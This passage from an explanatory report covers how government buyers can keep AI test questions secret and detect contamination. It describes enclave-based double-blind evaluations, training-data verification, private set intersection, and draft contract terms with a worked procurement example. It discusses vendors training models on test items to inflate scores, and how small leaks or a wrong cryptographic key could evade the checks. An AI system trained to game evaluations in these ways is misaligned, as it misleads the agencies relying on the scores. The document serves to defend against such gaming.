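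Casper and colleagues reply that a vendor's own employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality terms and rules against conflicts of interest. Vendors can give evaluators temporary accounts, log what they open and limit them to the files they need.

This works well for a specialist evaluator with strong security, but less well for a small agency that has never had to protect valuable files. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal measurements can let an evaluator reconstruct the weights even if the vendor never shares them. They propose a process in which the vendor can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

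### On-site testing, neutral parties and secure enclaves

The vendor can invite evaluators to its premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. On-site access is better suited to inspecting training records than to running a held-out test, because the test would require the evaluator to put its questions on the vendor's computers.

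A neutral third party can hold both the model and the test questions if both sides trust it. NIST offers this through its AI Technology Evaluation program, but agencies that use the program must accept that NIST will publish the results.

A secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, reduces how much the two sides need to trust a third party's staff. It keeps data encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed report of the software it is running, which each side can check before sending anything.

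Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. It worked as follows:

1. Each side prepared its private file and a made-up substitute in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the substitutes.
3. Both sides read and approved the program and checked the enclave's signed report.
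4. The enclave received the encrypted model and questions, ran the test, sent the results to the agreed recipient and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the rest was spent getting everyone to agree, even though they were all on the same call. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and only five rows of a public biology dataset. The procedure worked, but the trial did not establish whether it would work for a large commercial model.

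In August 2026, Google announced a more realistic trial using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation group AVERI ran unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI institute ran its own. This is the best evidence so far that a vendor can let outsiders test a commercial model without either side revealing confidential material.

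The trial ran on Google's cloud, so Google owned the hardware as well as the model. The enclave should prevent the owner from looking inside, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that earlier secure processors had weaknesses and that a cluster of secure processors might leak information through message timing. An acquirer that distrusts the vendor should rent the enclave from another company. It should also keep sample questions and answer keys out of the test program, because the vendor reads that program before approving it.

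NIST has since agreed to work with OpenMined's software on evaluations that involve confidential data or models, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. That could eventually save each agency from designing its own arrangement.

### METR's access to Anthropic

An evaluator can also negotiate to work inside the company. METR did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. An acquirer checking for contamination would have to negotiate over some of the same kinds of records, although METR's assessment did not check for contamination itself.

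According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The terms let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information from METR's published report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

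The access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that METR received a private version of a report Anthropic had published in August. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it estimated a factor just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

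Some questions remained unresolved even with inside access. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included other companies' models in the calculation. One explanation it considered was that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Held-out tests are better suited to checking this explanation than interviews and internal charts.

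Unlike METR's public readers, an acquirer can read confidential evidence by agreeing not to disclose it. Its contract therefore needs separate rules for what the evaluator may see, what the evaluator may tell the acquirer, and what anyone may publish. Otherwise the vendor could withhold evidence from the acquirer by invoking a right to redact the public report.

### Which provenance records can show that an item was absent

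Most provenance records describe a dataset without listing everything in it. They can give evaluators reason to suspect that a model was trained on the test, for instance by naming a website where someone had posted it, but they can rarely rule this out.

| Record | What it contains | Can it show that a test item was absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Data card | A summary of where a dataset came from, how people collected it and what it is for | No |
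| SPDX or CycloneDX bill of materials | A machine-readable list of components, which can include datasets, versions and hashes | Only if the list is complete and the evaluator can search the files |
| EU summary of training content | Main data sources, large public datasets and the most heavily used websites | No |
| Open training data, such as OLMo's | The text itself | Yes for exact copies, if the release is complete |

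Software companies use bills of materials to list the parts of a program, and the SPDX and CycloneDX formats for these lists now have fields for AI. A dataset's hash lets evaluators confirm that they have the right file, but it doesn't show whether the file contains a particular question.

The European Commission's 2025 template for summarizing training data requires most developers of general-purpose models to list only the top 10% of websites, ranked by how much text they collected from each. The summary may therefore omit a small site where a test was posted. A large site might be listed, but the summary won't show which of its millions of pages the developer used.

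The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, along with a tool that matches a model's output to passages in that data. An evaluator with secret questions should download the data and search it privately, since typing the questions into a public search page would expose them.

Signatures can make a record harder to alter. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that tie dataset versions, code and settings to the hash of the finished model. An acquirer could then confirm that a statement belongs to the file it received. But a signature only shows who made a claim, and a vendor can sign a false or incomplete list of training datasets. Some vendors may not have the records to make a complete list. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research that found missing or ambiguous information about the sources and licenses of widely used datasets.

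### Proof of training data

A vendor could also hand over a clean dataset that is not the one it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check whether a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights:

1. Before training, the vendor hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a random number to make a "seed". The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single item changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterward that fits the same weights.
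2. During training, the vendor regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. The vendor gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights and data order.
5. The verifier tests a sample of the data to see whether the model learned each item when the vendor says it did.
6. The verifier looks for suspiciously large changes between checkpoints, repeats the training for those stretches and a few random ones, and compares the results with the vendor's checkpoints.

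The fifth step works because a model briefly remembers its most recent training data better than other text. For each item, the verifier calculates

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the item

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the model's loss averages 3.2 on unseen text and is 3.0 on a test item. The difference, 0.2, is the item's memorization score. If the score was 0.05 at the previous checkpoint, the increase suggests that the model trained on the item between the two checkpoints.

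Testing 1% of the data this way added about 1.3% to the computing cost of training. For a training run with $100 million in computing costs, that would be $1.3 million, not counting any training the verifier repeats. The experiments used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and published models of up to a billion parameters, all far smaller than the best commercial models. The vendor also has to reveal almost everything, and the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce part of the training run.

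The method is least reliable at detecting small amounts of undeclared data, such as test questions, which is what an acquirer most needs it to do. The memorization check can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Repeating the training can, and it did when Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of different data to one stretch. But 500 test questions of 100 tokens each total 50,000 tokens, about 0.0006% of the 8.8 billion in their experiment, and they acknowledge that the method misses small additions. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

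*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that records every update to the weights. It hashes each batch of data and takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the model trains on that batch. Each entry depends on the one before, so a vendor can't remove a step without breaking the chain. The system also repeats a random 1% of updates to check them. It slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. It almost always caught added data in amounts large enough to corrupt a model, which the 2023 memorization check could not do.

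A leaked test can be harder to catch because it may affect very few updates. If a vendor slips undeclared questions into *k* updates, the chance that the system repeats at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

That is about 4% for four updates and 76% for 144. In the experiments on forgetting, four copies of each test question were enough to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 17 points. An acquirer could ask for more frequent checks, at a higher cost. The practical version of the system also assumes that the vendor can't tamper with a disguised program running on the vendor's own computers.

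Cryptographers are working on proofs that would require less trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' queries about them. Liu and Sharma say that most such methods are still too slow, and that one takes up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* applies the idea to fine-tuning. This is a sensible place to start because fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining and leaked test questions are likely to enter at that stage.

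### Searching training data without revealing the questions

An evaluator reveals its test questions if it sends them to the vendor and asks for a search of the training records. Sending hashes of the questions is not much safer, because the vendor can hash its own files and see which ones match. It can also hash likely questions until it finds a match.

The evaluator can instead write a search program and run it where the data are. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2023 trial with the video site Dailymotion in which outside researchers analyzed private viewing data without seeing them. EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes a similar project in which the evaluator used OpenMined's software to study how much harmful material a language model's training data contained. The evaluator started with made-up data in the same format. To protect a held-out set as well,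 the evaluator should run the search inside an enclave that returns the results only to the evaluator.

A cryptographic method called private set intersection can do the job without an enclave. Both sides break their text into runs of, say, 13 words and convert each run into a number. The search then works like this:

1. The vendor locks every number from its training data with a secret key and gives the evaluator the locked list.
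2. The evaluator locks the numbers from its questions with its own key and sends them to the vendor.
3. The vendor adds its lock to each one and sends them back.
4. The evaluator removes its own lock. Each number now has only the vendor's lock, so the evaluator can look for it in the vendor's list.

In symbols, if *x* is the number for one run of words, *a* is the evaluator's key and *b* is the vendor's, the last step works because

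((xᵃ)ᵇ)^(1/a) = xᵇ

The vendor never sees *x* and can't work it out from the locked version. The evaluator can't read the vendor's data either. The evaluator needs the vendor's help for every run it checks, so the vendor can limit the number of checks and prevent the evaluator from searching for every copyrighted book it can think of.

This would be expensive but feasible for a large model. Training data of 10 trillion words would produce about 10 trillion runs. At 8 bytes per run, the locked list would take 80 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. If one processor core can lock 20,000 numbers a second, a thousand cores would finish in about six days. With 500 questions of about 50 runs each, the chance of any accidental match would be about 1.4%.

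A dishonest vendor could use the wrong key so that nothing matches. To catch this, the evaluator can mix in passages that the vendor has certainly trained on, such as well-known encyclopedia articles. The vendor can't tell which locked numbers are the decoys, so if they don't match, the evaluator knows something is wrong. The evaluator can't use decoys to detect an embarrassing file that the vendor left off its list, and needs some proof that the list covers the data used to produce the weights.

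The method also finds only exact sequences of words. To catch reworded questions, the evaluator could run a language model as a judge inside an enclave, starting with the fine-tuning data to keep the cost down. If either search finds a match, the evaluator will probably have to show the vendor that question to find out how it got into the training data, and should then retire it from the test.

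## Contract terms that follow from the evidence, with a worked example

An evaluator can search a vendor's training data only with the vendor's agreement, and most other protections for a held-out set also require it. The terms below are for a US federal agency, and its lawyers would need to adapt them.

### The draft terms

> 1. "Test Items" means the questions, documents, answers and scoring instructions that the Agency uses for testing, and any copy, paraphrase, translation or exercise derived from them. "Vendor Group" means the Vendor, its affiliates, and any subcontractor or model developer that receives a Test Item.

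A definition limited to exact copies would let a vendor train on reworded questions. The second definition covers only companies that receive test items, because a developer that published its model's weights and never deals with the agency has no reason to sign a contract. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, told GSA that flowdown duties for such developers were unworkable. Will quotes an Nvidia executive who said obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

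> 2. The Agency owns the Test Items, and the Agency or its Evaluator keeps every copy. The Vendor may use a Test Item only to return the model's answer to it.

Because OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems, it could decide who else examined them. Standard data terms can also give vendors too many rights. The sample language in GovEx's *Data Ownership and Usage Terms for Government Contracts* lets a vendor use government data to "develop, test, and support" the agency's product, which would allow the vendor to tune the product on test questions.

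> 3. No member of the Vendor Group may log, keep or read a Test Item, train any model on it, or use it to choose between versions of a model. Each member must agree to this in writing before it receives a Test Item. The ban covers models released after this contract ends and lasts until the Agency releases the item in writing.

A question that the vendor logs this year could otherwise enter the model it offers under the next contract.

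> 4. Tests run on computers that the Agency controls. If the Vendor cannot deliver the model, tests run in a secure enclave operated by an independent company. If that is also impracticable, they run on the Vendor's servers, through the same service that Agency staff use.

Whoever controls the computer running the test can usually read the questions. Testing the same service that staff use makes it harder for the vendor to submit a version made specially for the test.

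> 5. The Vendor provides answers and token probabilities for every test. The Agency may also order a test of the weights in an enclave or a search of the training data by the Evaluator, at prices fixed in this contract.

A vendor has less reason to overcharge for access while it still has competitors. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, by the research group TAIRC, reports that OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose weights. An enclave test is consistent with that advice because the agency never sees the weights.

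> 6. With each release, the Vendor delivers a list of every dataset it has trained the model on since the last release, with the source, dates and hash of each. It signs a statement that the list is complete and that it used no data from the Agency's accounts in training. It keeps the datasets until three years after this contract ends.

The list helps an evaluator trace a leak, and a false signed statement gives the agency a stronger legal claim than a suspicious score does.

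> 7. Before each test, the Vendor gives the Agency a hash of the weights and a hash of a configuration file that lists the system's instructions, filters, document sources and tools. The Vendor may not put a version with different hashes into service without telling the Agency first.

A score applies only to the version tested, and TAIRC warns that changing an instruction or filter can invalidate earlier testing even if the product keeps its name. An agency can't check the hash of a model on the vendor's servers, but a vendor that reports a false hash has broken the contract.

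> 8. The Agency may retest at any time, and will retest if the hash changes, the hosting company changes, Test Items leak publicly or the model's answers change without explanation. The Vendor may not replace the version in use until the new version passes, and must keep the old version available for 60 days after a failed test. If a release scores at least 5 points higher on an old pack of items than on a new one, the Vendor must let the Evaluator search its training records within 15 days, without charge.

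An agency will be under pressure to accept a bad new version if it has no working old one. OMB's M-25-22, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before deployment, or that vendors roll back versions that fail.

> 9. After a test, the Agency tells the Vendor only whether the release passed and whether the old and new packs differed enough to trigger a search. When the Agency retires a pack, it may give the items to the Vendor for repairs.

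Exact scores and lists of errors would help the vendor fit its model to the test, but its engineers need some examples to work on.

> 10. The Agency budgets $7,500 a year for new Test Items. If a member of the Vendor Group exposes Test Items or trains on them, the Vendor pays $15 for each item the Agency must replace.

An agency with no money for new questions will keep using the exposed ones. The charge for replacing them has to be a reasonable estimate of the cost, because courts won't enforce a penalty.

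> 11. A release trained on Test Items does not conform to this contract, whatever its score, unless the Agency or its contractors made those items public.

This makes training on the test items a breach in itself, even if accidental. The exception protects a vendor that collected the items from the web after the agency leaked them.

An agency should also put its test terms in the contract's schedule of supplies and services, or state in an addendum that they override the vendor's software license. The government's standard clause for commercial purchases, reprinted in SamSearch's *FAR 52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), ranks the parts of a contract in case they conflict. The schedule comes first and the specification last. Addenda, including software licenses, rank above the clause's own paragraphs on inspection and warranty, so a vendor's license could override the government's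 standard warranty.

### A three-year purchase of a document-triage model

Suppose an agency pays $3 million over three years for a model that sorts 40,000 incoming letters a month by subject and urgency. The vendor runs the model on its own servers and releases a new version every six months.

The agency picks 2,000 past letters at random, and two employees independently label each one. A program then assigns the letters at random to four packs of 500, called A, B, C and D. If each employee takes five minutes per letter and an hour of staff time costs $90, labeling a pack costs $7,500, or $15 per letter.

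The agency wants the model to sort 85% of letters correctly. It sets the pass mark slightly lower, at 410 out of 500 (82%), to allow for bad luck. A model with a true accuracy of 85% will still fail about 3% of the time, so it has about a one-in-six chance of failing at least once over six releases. The lower pass mark also means that a model with a true accuracy of 80% will pass about one time in seven.

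| Month | Release | Pack that decides | Old pack run for comparison | What the vendor hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A (new) | None | Pass |
| 6 | 2 | A | None | Pass |
| 12 | 3 | B (new) | A | Pass. The agency then retires A and releases its items |
| 18 | 4 | B | None | Pass |
| 24 | 5 | C (new) | B | Fail, and the packs differed by enough to trigger a search |
| 30 | 6 | C, if all goes well | None | Pass or fail |

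Pack D stays in reserve. Using each pack for two decisions is a compromise, because the vendor's servers have already received the questions by the second decision. The feedback itself does little harm if the vendor learns only whether it passed or failed the first time. A second use then raises the worst-case error on 500 items from 6.1 points to 6.9.

At month 24, release 5 gets 430 letters right on pack B, the old pack (86%), and 400 on pack C (80%). A gap this large in favor of the old pack would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Acceptance depends on the pack C score, so the release fails and staff keep using release 4.

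The agency now has reason to doubt release 4 as well, since it passed pack B six months after the vendor's servers first received those letters. The agency should run release 4 on pack C, since doing so exposes no new questions to the vendor. Suppose it gets 420 right (84%). Staff can then keep using it, and release 5 appears to be a worse model.

The agency also needs to know whether pack C is harder than pack B. Random assignment makes a large difference unlikely, but the agency can check by running both packs on its own computers with an open-weight model that it downloaded before the first test. If that model scores 70% on B and 69% on C, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the 6 points.

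The evaluator then searches the vendor's training data for letters from pack B. What follows depends on the search:

- If the evaluator finds them, release 5 breaks the contract for a second reason, and the vendor pays $7,500 to replace the pack.
- If the records are complete and the evaluator finds nothing, the vendor owes nothing for the pack. The gap may have been luck or reworded copies that the search missed. The agency retires pack B anyway.
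- If the vendor can't produce the records, it has broken the terms on records, and the agency doesn't have to prove that it trained on anything.

Release 5 has still failed in all three cases. Once the search is over, the agency can give the vendor pack B to help with repairs, then test the repaired release on pack D. If release 5 had scored 90% on B and 84% on C, it would have passed, but the vendor would still have had to open its records.

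The agency has now used its reserve, so it writes pack E for release 6. If it draws pack E from recent letters, the mix of subjects may differ from that in the other four packs. A gap between the scores on D and E would then be harder to interpret, so the agency should again run both packs on the downloaded model.

### How the vendor can contest a failure

The contract can let a vendor challenge the answer key without showing it the remaining questions.

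Before the first test, the evaluator combines each letter with its correct label, its pack and a different random string, and hashes the combination. It gives all 2,000 hashes and a hash of the scoring program to the vendor and to a neutral expert whom both sides chose at signing. The random strings keep the hashes from revealing the answer key, but the vendor can later check that a retired letter's label has not changed since the first day.

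Suppose the vendor contests the failure of release 5 within the ten business days the contract allows. The expert confirms that pack C matches its hashes, reruns the scoring program on the saved answers, and relabels all 500 letters without seeing the old labels. At five minutes per letter, the relabeling takes about 42 hours.

The expert should check every letter, including those marked correct. Suppose the expert finds that the answer key was wrong and the model was right on 12 of the 100 failures. Correcting only those would raise the score from 400 to 412, a pass. But the key and the model made the same mistake on four of the other 400 letters, so the correct score is 408 and the release still fails.

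The expert reports the corrected total and the kinds of mistakes, without quoting any letters. If the vendor needs to see a particular letter to make its case, the agency can show it and then retire it. The vendor can also fairly estimate the share of wrong labels in pack C from pack A, which it already has, because the agency assigned the letters at random.

The FAR's *Part 46* (2025), the government's overhauled rules on quality, requires the agency's rejection notice to give reasons and says that a late notice may imply acceptance. The contract should say that the pass mark, the pack's hash and the fact of failure are sufficient reasons.

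The expert's finding serves only as evidence, because a contracting officer must still make the formal decision, which the vendor can appeal. Under the standard commercial clause, the vendor must keep working during the dispute. Both sides should agree in the contract to ask any court or appeals board to show the remaining items only to outside lawyers and experts.

### Remedies, and which ones need proof of intent

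An agency can use most remedies without proving that anyone meant to cheat.

| Remedy | What the agency must show | Must it prove intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection or free repair | The release failed the test or broke another term | No |
| Price reduction | The same, and repair is impossible or won't fix the fault | No |
| Warranty claim | The release is unfit for the purpose in the contract or breaks an express promise | No |
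| Reopening acceptance for a latent defect | The fault existed at acceptance, and a reasonable inspection would have missed it | No |
| Reopening acceptance for a gross mistake amounting to fraud | The vendor misled the agency through a very serious error | No |
| Reopening acceptance for fraud | The vendor deliberately misled the agency | Yes |
| Termination for cause | The vendor broke the contract and did not put it right | No |
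| False Claims Act | A false claim or statement that mattered to payment | It must prove knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, but not a specific intent to defraud |
| Release of weights from escrow | An event that the contract lists | No |

The agency is in its strongest position before it officially accepts the product. The FAR's *Unique Requirements Regarding Terms and Conditions for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* assumes that the government will rely on the vendor's assurances for simple products. For complex products or critical uses, other procedures may be more appropriate, and the contracting officer must then write them into an addendum. Part 46 normally directs agencies to rely on a commercial vendor's own quality checks until the vendor submits the product. The addendum should therefore schedule the held-out test after the vendor submits each release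 and before the agency accepts it.

The standard commercial clause limits when an agency can act on a defect after acceptance. The government must act within a reasonable time of when it found or should have found the defect, and before any substantial change in the item's condition, unless the defect caused the change. A vendor might argue that each new release is such a change. On that reading, an agency that learned in month 26 that release 3 had been trained on its letters could be too late. The contract should state that retraining or replacing the model doesn't end the agency's rights.

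For custom products bought at a fixed price, the FAR's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026) makes acceptance final except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. *The Magic Keys*, a legal article, adds warranty rights as a fourth way to reopen it. Contamination is probably a latent defect, since a good score conceals it. But a vendor could argue that the agency would have noticed it by comparing two packs, so an express warranty is safer. The fixed-price clause also lets the government charge the vendor for a retest after a rejection. The commercial clause doesn't, so the agency should add a term that does.

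An express warranty also matters because the commercial clause otherwise excludes consequential damages for accepted items. If the model files an urgent letter as routine and the agency has to pay compensation, the agency probably can't recover that money from the vendor without such a warranty.

The law doesn't set the size of an "equitable" price reduction. In the example, a release that scores 80% instead of the required 85% would misfile about 2,000 extra letters a month, or 12,000 in six months. If each one costs $4 to correct, a reduction of $48,000 would be reasonable. The two sides will agree on this formula more easily at signing than after a failure.

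Before terminating a commercial contract for poor performance, the agency must notify the vendor and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the agency then terminates, its preferred remedy is to buy a replacement and charge the vendor the extra cost. If one year and $1 million remain on the contract and the replacement costs $1.3 million, the vendor would owe $300,000. According to Will, GSA's clause separately caps what a vendor owes for shutting down a system at 25% of the affected order.

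If a judge later finds the termination unjustified, it becomes a termination for the government's convenience, and the agency must pay for the work done and reasonable closing costs. A failed test on new questions is a much safer ground for termination than a 6-point gap between packs.

The False Claims Act has heavier penalties: three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim. Suppose the vendor's invoice includes a signed statement that no agency data was used in training. If its managers knew this was false, or deliberately avoided finding out, the agency may have a case. A gap between test scores doesn't show what they knew, so the agency would need emails, logs or a witness. The act lets whistleblowers sue and keep a share of the money, which gives an engineer who saw the training files a reason to come forward. Defendants have challenged that provision as unconstitutional.

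The false statement must also have been material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labeling a requirement a condition of payment helps show materiality but doesn't prove it. The Court also said that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence the violation wasn't material. An agency that discovers contamination should therefore think carefully before approving the next invoice.

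Section numbers for these rules may change. The FAR's overhauled *Part 12* (2025), on commercial purchases, moves termination to section 12.304, and the subpart that used to cover it now covers very small purchases. Officials have proposed making the overhaul permanent, so the agency should check which version its contract uses.

### Escrow of the weights

In an escrow arrangement, an independent company holds a copy of the vendor's software and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy. For an AI model, the deposit should include the weights, the code that runs them and the configuration file from each release the agency tests.

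Escrow makes disputes easier to settle. If the vendor replaces release 5 before the expert has finished, the escrow company can repeat the test on the deposited copy in an enclave. The contract can allow this without giving the agency the weights. M-25-22 also directs agencies to ensure that the components they need to operate and monitor a system remain available for as long as necessary.

The escrow company should load each deposit, check its hashes and confirm that it gives the same answers as the live service on some ordinary letters. Otherwise, a missing file may go unnoticed until the agency needs it. The agency must also have hardware that can run the model. Many vendors will refuse escrow for their most valuable models because they fear theft. An agency is more likely to get escrow for a smaller model or one that the vendor fine-tuned for the agency.

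### A reduced version for a buyer with little bargaining power

A small city buying a standard subscription won't get most of these terms. It could ask for one paragraph:

> The Vendor will not train any model on the Buyer's inputs or the answers to them, and will delete both within 30 days. The Buyer may test the service and share the results with its advisers. The Vendor will give 30 days' notice before it replaces the model. If a new version fails the Buyer's test, the Buyer may cancel and receive a refund for the unused period.

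Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of GSA's clause without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. Without the vendor's agreement, the city can keep its questions secret, hold some in reserve and look up the model's planned retirement date. It should also run its own scoring program. Zava notes that OpenAI's tools for running evaluations were due to shut down on November 30, so a buyer that depended on them would have had to rebuild its test.

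| What the buyer gives up | Protection it loses |
|---|---|
| Tests on its own computers or in an enclave | The vendor receives every question, and the buyer has to trust it to delete them |
| Training records and searches | The buyer can suspect a leak but can't trace it |
| Hashes | It can't prove which version it tested |
| A guaranteed old version | It may have to choose between a worse model and none |
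| Payment for exposed items | It pays for new questions even if the vendor leaked the old ones |
| Neutral expert and escrow | It has no agreed way to settle a dispute or rerun an old test |

A small buyer will also have fewer questions. With 300, it could use 150 before buying and 150 when the model changes, but a difference of less than about 9 points between the two scores could easily be due to chance. Several cities that sort similar letters could share the cost of a larger test, as long as one organization holds the questions for all of them.

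If the vendor will agree to only one change, the right to cancel is probably the most useful, because the buyer needs only to show that the new version failed. Many vendors already promise not to train on business customers' data, but buyers have little means of checking whether they keep that promise.
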